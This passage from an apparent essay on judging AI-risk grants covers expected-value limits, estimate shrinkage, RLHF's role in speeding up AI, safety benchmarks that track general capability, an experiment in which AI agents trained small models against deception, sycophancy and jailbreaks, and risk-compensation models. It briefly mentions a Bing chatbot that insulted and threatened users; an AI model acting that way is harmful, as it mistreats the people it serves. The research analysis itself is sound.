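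The ceiling can lead to bizarre choices when the stakes are large. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss decides between many years of happy life and about an hour of misery. One option offers 10^10 happy years if the coin lands heads. The other offers 10^80, but adds one second to the misery if it lands tails. If 10^10 years is close to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years. Multiplying both prizes by the same number can also reverse a choice. A 90% chance of saving two people may be better than saving one for certain, but a 90% chance of saving two trillion would be worse than saving one trillion for certain, because both prizes are worth about the same near the ceiling.

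A ceiling on value brings back the Egyptian problem in a worse form. If life has gone very well in enough distant galaxies, the world is already near the ceiling, and relieving poverty on Earth has almost no value. A ceiling can also still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation concealed a terrible past. Extra benefits add almost nothing if the world has always been good, so a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

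Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a corresponding limit on how bad things can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it. This matters for AI risk because the deaths of everyone now alive would be a loss, while the absence of future generations is more naturally seen as a missed gain. A funder who limits how much gains can count, but not losses, could count the deaths in full and still reject the largest estimates of N.

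### Pulling a noisy estimate towards the prior

Another way to resist the wager is to doubt the estimate. Karnofsky made this case in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a year before his criticism of the Singularity Institute. He objected to taking a rough calculation at face value without asking how common such good results are, not to weighing outcomes by probability.

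The website BeerAdvocate handles a similar problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The starting score of 3.66 acts as a prior, which affects a beer's score less as it gets more real reviews.

Charities have no reviews to count, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the version for normal distributions. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is E with an error of standard deviation e, the adjusted estimate is

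(m/s² + E/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Suppose m is 0, s is 1, and a grant's estimated value is 10. If the estimate's error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. It falls to 1 with an error of 3, and to about 0.1 with an error of 10. If the error is always as large as the estimate itself, X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 100 is then worth about 0.01, less than a claim of 10, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

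The result in this example depends almost entirely on the prior. On a normal curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. Defenders of existential-risk charities reply that nobody's experience of charities justifies being that sure no exceptional one exists. They also warn that a cautious researcher may already have lowered the estimate, so applying the prior could adjust it twice.

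A prior with thicker tails gives the evidence more influence. Suppose one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Recognising a friend's face in a foreign city is strong enough evidence to overcome even longer odds, but an estimate built from a chain of guessed inputs is much weaker evidence.

Asteroid surveys provide some evidence about what work against extinction can achieve. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out one in the near future. If the surveys had made it possible to prevent any such impact this century, they would have cost about $12,500 per expected life saved, counting only people alive today. That is more than malaria nets cost per life saved, but not absurdly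 more.

The earlier million-dollar example shows how much the shape of the prior matters. Its estimate of $125 per expected life, 28 times as good as nets, depended on four guesses. Suppose each guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so the combined error has a standard deviation of a factor of 100. Suppose also that the typical grant of this kind is a tenth as good as nets, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten around that. Applying the formula to the logarithms gives a most likely multiple of 0.3, so the grant is probably worse than nets. But the average multiple is 2.6, because the possible values extend much further above 0.3 than below it.

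So Karnofsky's adjustment removes about nine-tenths of the estimated value but still leaves a case for the grant. Most of the remaining value comes from the assumed prior, which has an average of 1.4 before anyone makes an estimate. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and he thought people could rarely make a reasonable adjustment by explicit calculation.

### The optimizer's curse

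Choosing the grant that looks best makes the problem worse, even if nobody inflates the estimates. Suppose ten proposals would each save exactly 100 lives, and the funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177, so a funder who picks that proposal will, on average, expect to save about 177 lives but save only 100. With a standard deviation of 10 lives, the highest estimate would average about 115. If half the estimates have large errors and half have small ones, the highest will usually be one with large errors. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it means that the option that looks best is the one most likely to have been overestimated, especially when its estimate is noisy.

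Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities informally still has uncertainty, possible bias and a process that resembles optimisation, so avoiding spreadsheets does not prevent the optimizer's curse. It mentions two earlier responses, Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* and a 2011 post by Karnofsky that did not directly mention the curse. Adjusting each estimate towards an accurate prior would remove the bias, since the estimates with the largest errors would fall the furthest. A funder of AI risk research has to guess both the prior and the size of the errors, so some overestimation will probably remain. A donor who chose the field because its estimates were the highest has already selected for overestimates before reading any proposals.

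### Where the views recommend different grants

The minimum value of d, the amount by which a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe, depends on the view. The table applies each view to a $1 million grant that competes with malaria nets for funding. The threshold and ceiling values are only examples.

| View | Smallest d at which the grant does better than nets |
|---|---|
| Ignore any difference below one in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
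| Expected value, counting the 8 billion people now alive | 1 in 28 million |
| Utility with a ceiling equal to 100 billion lives | 1 in 350 million |
| Expected value, counting 10 quadrillion future lives | 1 in 35 trillion |
| Expected value, with no limit on the lives at stake | No minimum |

At a probability of one in a million, only a funder who ignores small differences would refuse the grant. Any other funder can support it without being a fanatic or giving weight to future generations. Below one in 28 million, the case for the grant depends on future lives, and below one in 350 million, this particular ceiling rules it out. Following expected value down to one in a trillion requires something close to fanaticism, because that is well below the one in a billion that Wilkinson takes from Tarsney.

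These figures apply when d is known. If d is a guess, the funder should adjust it first, and the adjustment can change which grant is better. A guessed one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone now alive is worth 8,000 expected lives at face value, but only about 740 after the adjustment in the million-dollar example. A well-supported one-in-ten-million chance is worth 800, so it is the better grant even though its stated probability is lower.

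That adjustment also used a logarithmic scale, on which every grant does at least some good. A prior for AI risk research has to allow for grants that raise the probability of catastrophe. With such a prior, a noisy estimate may not even show whether a grant does good or harm.

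## Checking whether the research speeds up AI development

A grant can make catastrophe more likely by speeding up the development of advanced AI, because everyone working on safety then has less time. Safety research sometimes has this effect by making AI systems more capable, which is called a capability spillover. Warnings about powerful AI can also persuade some people to build it.

### How a safety technique ended up in ChatGPT

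People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It deals with goals that people recognise when they see them but can't write down as a rule. A person looks at two outputs from an AI system and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts what people will pick. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

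e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so an output that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original system until its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People can then compare some of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, first wrote about training AI on human preferences in 2015. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano wanted a foundation for harder safety methods, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge. An early prototype with language models did not look promising, but his colleagues finished a first language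 project in 2019, and a follow-up made the method nearly ready for products.

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper applied the method to GPT-3, its large language model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

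### Christiano's defence and his estimates

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that early RLHF work had done more good than harm. He reasoned that researchers can't productively study the harder problems until they have built the simple solution and seen how it fails, and that the more ambitious methods use the same parts. He also expected safety research to contribute only a small part of total capability progress, since safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

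Christiano thought that delaying RLHF would have achieved little in any case, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly when they noticed their mistake. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of going slower. His argument assumes that people would rush after the delay, but one commenter objected that they could use the delay to decide not to.

He says his figures are guesses. He put himself among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not in the top ten. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

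Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free and convenient chat assistant, and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought ordinary training on well-written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

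Two comparisons bear on what RLHF added, but neither isolates its effect. The first is between two OpenAI models from that year. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on example answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the example answers for text-davinci-002 included outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it already used human feedback in a broad sense, and the two models may also have learned from different underlying data. Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023 and which, according to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

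They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have done the same work. Christiano thought RLHF was inevitable and that another OpenAI team would probably have built it for ChatGPT. A critic answered that the work must then have been useless for safety as well. Christiano replied that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is right, but the work brought forward the products as well as whatever safety research depended on it. Christiano also conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. This weakens his case, because researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF while working on other things.

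So the critics are right that safety research produced a commercially valuable technique, and the disagreement is over whether it cost days or months.

### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging safety research by the balance between safety and general capabilities. A model's score on a safety test may rise because a researcher made the model safer, or because the researcher made it more intelligent, which raises its other scores too. A more intelligent model is less likely to cause careless accidents, but it is more dangerous in the wrong hands or out of control. The paper calls the unintended gain in general capabilities a "capabilities externality". It advises researchers to measure this gain alongside the safety gain and, if they want to be especially cautious, to avoid it altogether.

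Training on human preferences is one of their examples, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness is another. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging better how sure it should be, or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more facts makes a model more capable, so they tell safety researchers to work on the other two. They use anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it has seen, to show that research can improve safety without improving capabilities. More accurate image models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate.

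Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice conflicts with Christiano's argument for building simple solutions first. Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study the long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without them, and that other people will build more capable systems anyway. This answer works for researchers who can choose their problems, but it is less convincing if, as Christiano believed, the problems that can be studied without better systems are the wrong ones.

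The proposed ratio also isn't enough to tell whether a project lowers risk. A ten-point gain on a test of honesty and a one-point gain on a test of mathematics have no common unit. A project that doesn't affect capabilities may also not affect safety.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many standard safety tests measure something other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which combined its results on twelve tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71%. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse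 of the other.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, written for the same research as QuALITY | 77.7% |
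| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first five safety tests in the table therefore correlate with general ability at least as strongly as an ordinary capability test. About half of all the safety tests correlated strongly with it. The morality test and the tests for bad behaviour give opposite results, presumably because a model can answer moral questions correctly and still behave badly.

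These correlations are weaker evidence of acceleration than they may look, because the fact that more capable models score higher on TruthfulQA does not show that research on TruthfulQA makes models more capable. A high correlation is mainly a warning that developers will raise the score anyway as they build larger models, so a grant to raise it may change nothing. An applicant could also do ordinary capability research and report it as safety research. Ren and colleagues say this happens partly because researchers want to please grantmakers.

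The history of GPQA supports this warning. Its creators built it to test whether humans can supervise a system that knows more than they do. It later became one of seven tasks in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents can make other models more capable.

### Automated safety research

To find out how safety training affects capabilities, researchers have to train models and measure both their safety and their capabilities. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a large experiment that did this, and it raises a further worry because AI agents did the research. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, were asked to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

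Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result on a shared forum. Each method was scored on the fraction of the gap it closed between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour. This was averaged over three to five public tests in a way that lowered the score of any method that neglected one of them. A test that the agents never saw was used to check whether the improvement was real.

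According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. On deception they closed 85%, while the methods of six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8.

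Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. General knowledge held steady or improved with eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics with seven, but the ability to follow instructions fell with all ten. These results are some evidence that this kind of training doesn't spill over into general capabilities. But the check screened only for losses, so a method that made the model much more capable would have passed. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it could also miss a change of about ten points in either direction.

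The procedure could also be used outside safety research. Chen and colleagues checked for damage partly with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and agents in *PostTrainBench* try to improve scores on the same set. Replacing the deception score with the mathematics score would turn the procedure into an automated capability researcher, and Anthropic has released the software for others to use.

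The release probably did little to speed up AI development, because other people were already automating capability research. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* reported that its best agent, with ten hours on one chip, brought models to an average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions leading developers had trained. Later in the year, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol brought one small model to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several groups that have given such agents shared memories and pools of resources, much like the forum in the safety experiment. A developer who wants faster capability research can therefore get the tools elsewhere.

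A more likely spillover is that automation lets developers safety-train their products with fewer resources. The winning solution for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 training examples. If that holds up, a developer could finish safety training, which every commercial model goes through, in days and release the model sooner.

The argument for accepting such drawbacks is that capability research will speed up regardless. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI systems start to improve AI, making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of work in very little time, so safety research needs AI's help too. But the experiment covered only misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of the remaining work has no clear test of success and that people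 make systematic mistakes when judging it. AI agents could then produce a convincing safety case with errors that nobody catches, even without trying to deceive anyone.

One proposal is to make AI systems better at reasoning about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy. It is hard to do this without also speeding up AI development. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues that poor reasoning about messy questions also holds back AI systems that do capability research. It gives the example of the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Advocates sometimes reply that an outside group is unlikely to teach large companies anything, but the post points out that they also tend to describe this research as easy and neglected. If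 it is easy, and the skill is useful for capability research as well, then outsiders can speed up the companies too. According to the post, it would be evidence against this view if researchers had improved such a skill in isolation, without a more general method.

Automated work on measurable misbehaviour therefore carries less risk of speeding up AI development than attempts to give AI systems better judgement. Unfortunately, the unsolved parts of safety research seem to require that judgement.

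### Warnings that attracted builders

Research can speed up AI development even if it produces no new techniques. Explaining why advanced AI is dangerous requires explaining why it may be possible and how much power it would bring, and some readers respond by starting companies to build it.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he named AI as his number one extinction risk for the century. He and Hassabis approached Peter Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute ran and Thiel supported. Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind, as did Jaan Tallinn, who had begun to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

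OpenAI started in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. Sam Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In an email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, he reasoned that nobody could stop people from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AI, by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been biased because Yudkowsky was a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI.

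Safety donors then helped fund OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, 60 times its grant to MIRI the year before. It expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. The grant supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI later said it had received in donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after which OpenAI no longer depended on charity. Open Philanthropy's influence was limited. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and most of the directors left.

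Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

This shows that concern about safety gave several founders a motive and some of their first money, but not how much later advanced AI would have come without it. Christiano points out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI's early work on training such models on large amounts of text had nothing to do with safety. But Google at first chose not to build much larger models with the transformer, while OpenAI did, and people who worried about safety helped train GPT-3. Christiano considers their involvement in language models a stronger argument for harm than RLHF. Other companies would probably have built similar systems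 eventually, but even a year's delay could matter a great deal.

Defenders also claim that cautious developers raise standards for everyone. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to the capabilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. They seem to have imitated Anthropic, although the British government was asking companies for such policies at the same time. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that a developer with good motives can reliably keep a large lead. Even if it could, they say, the money might reduce risk more if it were spent on safety research. The rivalry between these companies is another drawback.

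A new grant for AI risk research is unlikely to inspire another DeepMind, because investors no longer need to hear about powerful AI from people worried about it. The closer parallels today are programmes that train researchers, some of whom will go on to build the systems they studied, and grants to AI developers.

### What a lost month costs

To compare acceleration with a safety gain, a funder needs to know how much each month of safety research before advanced AI arrives reduces the risk. Suppose a research programme cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but brings advanced AI forward by two months. If each lost month raises the probability by 0.2 points, the programme still lowers it by 0.1 points overall (0.5 − 2 × 0.2). If each lost month raises it by 0.3 points, the programme raises it by 0.1 points overall. The two effects cancel at 0.25 points a month.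 A funder who doesn't know whether the true figure is above or below that can't tell whether the programme raises or lowers the risk, even if they accept the other figures.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that safety research would take about 50 years to remove the danger. Each lost year would therefore add about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, losing two months adds 0.17 points, and the programme still lowers the risk by 0.33 points overall. He calls the estimates very uncertain and hopes only that they are correct to within a factor of ten. If the risk added by the lost months were ten times higher, the programme would raise the overall risk by more than a point.

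The same sum shows how much RLHF had to contribute to safety to make up for the time it cost. Taking a few days as three, the estimates from the 2023 debate give these figures:

| Estimate | Time lost | Reduction needed at 1 point a year | Reduction needed at 0.2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | 3 days | 0.01 points | 0.02 points |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.08 points | 0.05 to 0.18 points |
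| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.15 to 0.31 points | 0.37 to 0.74 points |

RLHF accounts for only part of the time in the last two rows. To be worthwhile, the research needed to do only a little good if Christiano is right about the delay, but had to be one of the more successful safety projects ever if Habryka is right.

A small grant can speed up AI much less before it does net harm. The million-dollar grant in the earlier example lowered the risk by one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points. If bringing advanced AI forward by a year adds one point of risk, the grant does net harm once it brings AI forward by more than 53 minutes. If each month adds 0.2 points, the limit is 22 minutes. Nobody can measure such a small effect, and most grants probably have none. But a grant that sped up AI by even a ten-thousandth as much as RLHF did, on Habryka's estimate, would bring it forward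 by 8 to 16 minutes.

The harm from speeding up AI development also depends on when it happens. Christiano thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm because few people were then doing anything to reduce the risk, and he expected most of the useful work to happen once systems were close to dangerous. If he was right, the same speedup does more harm now that the field is larger and systems are closer to being dangerous.

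Some people think earlier AI would save lives by reducing other dangers. To explain this, McAleese distinguishes risks that build up for as long as humanity remains exposed, such as asteroid strikes, from the single jump in risk when a superintelligence arrives. A safe superintelligence could end the risks that build up, so each year of delay adds to them. In his view, speeding up makes sense if those other risks grow by more than the one point a year that safety research removes. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year.

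Human-made dangers are larger. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a risk of roughly 9% over a century from everything except AI, or about 0.09 points a year. Bringing AI forward by two months would avoid at most 0.015 points of that risk, and only if the AI proved safe. In the example where each month adds 0.3 points of risk, the net increase in risk would shrink from 0.1 to 0.085 points. The other risks would have to be nearly seven times as large as Ord's figures imply to cancel it. More capable models may also increase those risks before reducing them, since they can provide more information about biological weapons, as the correlations for 2024 showed.

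### What to look for in a proposal

The simplest check is whether the applicant's main measure of success would improve if someone just used a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety test's correlation with capabilities, which an applicant can calculate from published scores. If the correlation is high, the applicant should compare methods on one fixed model, so that a larger model can't account for the gain.

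Developers will adopt a method that makes their products more pleasant, more reliable or cheaper to run, whatever its inventors intend. This was foreseeable with RLHF, which trains models to give answers that people prefer. Developers might also pay for such work themselves, in which case a grant changes less. The proposals that deserve the most suspicion are those to improve general reasoning because safety research needs it, particularly if the applicant says both that progress will be easy and that companies won't benefit.

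Experiments should report capability gains as well as losses, and use tests large enough to detect them. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if a 200-question test can miss changes of up to 12 points, detecting 3-point changes would take about 3,200 questions. Researchers can also choose problems that persist or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy. These problems are less likely to be just a lack of general ability.

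If the research could still speed up AI development, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* suggests inviting critics to challenge the plan and writing down beforehand what the researchers will do with a dangerous result. A funder can make both a condition of the grant, while the applicant still has a reason to agree. For a training programme, the funder can ask where earlier graduates work and what they do. If the money goes to a developer, the funder should ask what the developer could not do without it and what rights the funder would keep once larger investors invested.

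## Checking whether developers use added safety to take more risk

Safety research can backfire even if it doesn't make AI systems more capable, because developers may respond to the added safety by building or releasing systems they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. This is called risk compensation. RLHF, for example, made chatbots more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models, whether or not RLHF also sped up AI development.

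Suppose a grant would lower the probability of catastrophe by d if developers didn't change their behavior, but they offset a fraction f of that reduction by taking more risk. The grant then lowers the probability by d × (1 − f). If f is one half, the million-dollar grant in the earlier example saves 4,000 expected lives instead of 8,000, at $250 each, which is still much cheaper than saving lives with malaria nets. If f is 1, the grant saves no lives in expectation, and if f is more than 1, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

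### Cars, race tracks and aeroplanes

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study that concluded American drivers had cancelled the whole benefit of car safety rules by driving more dangerously. According to doc.surf's *Risk compensation*, a reanalysis of his data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules. Later studies found risk compensation in many settings, but it generally offset less than half of the direct safety gain.

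Slate's *The insidious idea about "safety" that keeps putting us in danger* is harsher, and claims that tests of the idea usually give ambiguous results or contradict it. It adds that the idea came at a good time for motorcycle associations, which were lobbying against helmet laws. In 1975, every American state except California had a helmet law. The claim that safety measures don't work is convenient for anyone who would rather not adopt them, including AI developers.

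In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) gives two reasons not to dismiss risk compensation. Drivers would obviously drive more carefully if governments banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Studies can also miss a slow response, because drivers need time to notice that fewer of their friends are getting hurt, and governments need time to raise speed limits.

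Trammell thinks the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. He suspects this is because a racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while an ordinary driver gains little by speeding and an airline gains almost nothing by flying recklessly. So people respond most to added safety when danger is the main thing holding them back. For example, heroin causes fewer deaths than alcohol because far fewer people use it. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks it would eventually attract more users than alcohol has now, and kill more people.

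Aviation shows that safety improvements can increase crashes at first and reduce them later. Few people would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by giving up that safety.

### Trammell's model of a single developer

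In Trammell's model, a single developer chooses its level of capabilities, C, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. C covers both how capable the developer's AI is and how widely people use it, and is measured in units of value to the developer. A catastrophe has a value of zero and life without AI has a value of k, so the developer gets C + k if all goes well.

The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). This is 100% when C is zero, and it falls as capabilities increase and rises with safety work. The developer chooses C to maximise

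(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

A small increase in capabilities, x, makes the prize larger by a proportion x ÷ (C + k) and makes survival less likely by a proportion x ÷ S. The increase is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when C + k = S, so the best choice is

C = S − k.

If S is below k, the danger outweighs any benefit and the developer chooses C = 0. Otherwise, the developer chooses C = S − k, and the probability of survival is e^(−1 + k/S).

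If k is zero, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. This is because doubling S makes the developer double C. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, the chance of survival starts at 100% and falls towards 37% as safety work increases. Safety work improves the odds only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

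One commenter objected that in this formula any use of AI poses a threat of extinction, when some uses pose none. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable AI that is still perfectly safe. In that case k is larger, because it includes the value of all the harmless uses.

These results assume that more capability is always worth more to the developer. In practice, extra capability eventually costs more than it earns, so suppose that C cannot go above 3 and that k is 1. The last two columns of the table show a developer that makes the same calculation but believes people have done twice as much safety work as they really have.

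| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C) | Probability of survival | C chosen by the overconfident developer | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 3 | 69% |

For the well-informed developer, safety work first lowers the probability of survival and then raises it. When S goes from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 61% to 78% if the developer stayed at C = 1, but the developer moves to C = 3 and survival falls to 47%. After that, the developer has no further capabilities to add, so more safety work can only help. Survival returns to 61% when S reaches 6 and reaches 90% when S is about 28.

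The developer's choice in the middle columns is correct by its own standards. Its expected value rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 1.89 at S = 4 because the prize doubles from 2 to 4, which outweighs the lower chance of survival. A funder who also counts future generations would care more about survival and might not accept that trade. Trammell suspects that people who build AI care less about the distant future than people who work on safety. A commenter doubts this and thinks the two groups mostly want the same things but disagree about how large the risks are.

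### The assumptions behind the fall

The effect of safety work depends heavily on when it arrives. If the developer has already fixed its capabilities, the work makes survival more likely. Real developers take time to respond, and the full gain remains until they do. Trammell therefore expects risk compensation to be partial in most cases, although he thinks it should be more than complete when the developer is far below the limit and life without AI is better than a catastrophe. He doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI.

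The formula for survival also assumes that safety work helps in proportion at every level of capability, so that doubling S allows twice the capability at the same risk. Trammell compares this kind of safety work to a government that wants people to eat more carrots and funds better ways to grow them. Carrots become cheaper and people buy more of them, but they may buy more potatoes, fewer or the same number. Similarly, safety work makes capability less risky, so the developer builds more of it, and the probability of survival may rise, fall or stay the same. The exact formula matters less, because if survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer still keeps survival constant, at 67% instead of 37%. But if a technique makes today's systems safer and fails on more capable ones, it gives the developer no reason to build the more capable systems unless the developer believes it will work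 on them.

The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. A company that sees outsiders solving a problem may spend less on it, which economists call crowding out. That would reduce the value of a grant even if the company never built anything more dangerous.

### Adding competitors

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines several developers competing with one another. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Robert Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, or make them act according to human values, and explain it to every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies use are just as risky as before.

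The breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer. Each company can then accept some of the old risk again in return for better performance, and it has a strong reason to do so because its rivals can do the same. This competition can erase the whole safety gain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related model in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. Two equal companies each have a 50% chance. If one improves its performance by half, its chance rises to 60% (1.5 ÷ 2.5). If the other does the same, both are back at 50%, but with more dangerous systems.

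Safety research can still reduce risk if performance has a limit, as it did in Trammell's model when C was capped. Companies already at the limit can't trade extra safety for more performance. If they are below it, a modest safety breakthrough may not reduce risk at all, while a larger one takes them to the limit and then starts to reduce risk. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research may raise the limit if it leads to new technology, in which case companies would again offset some of the added safety by taking more risk.

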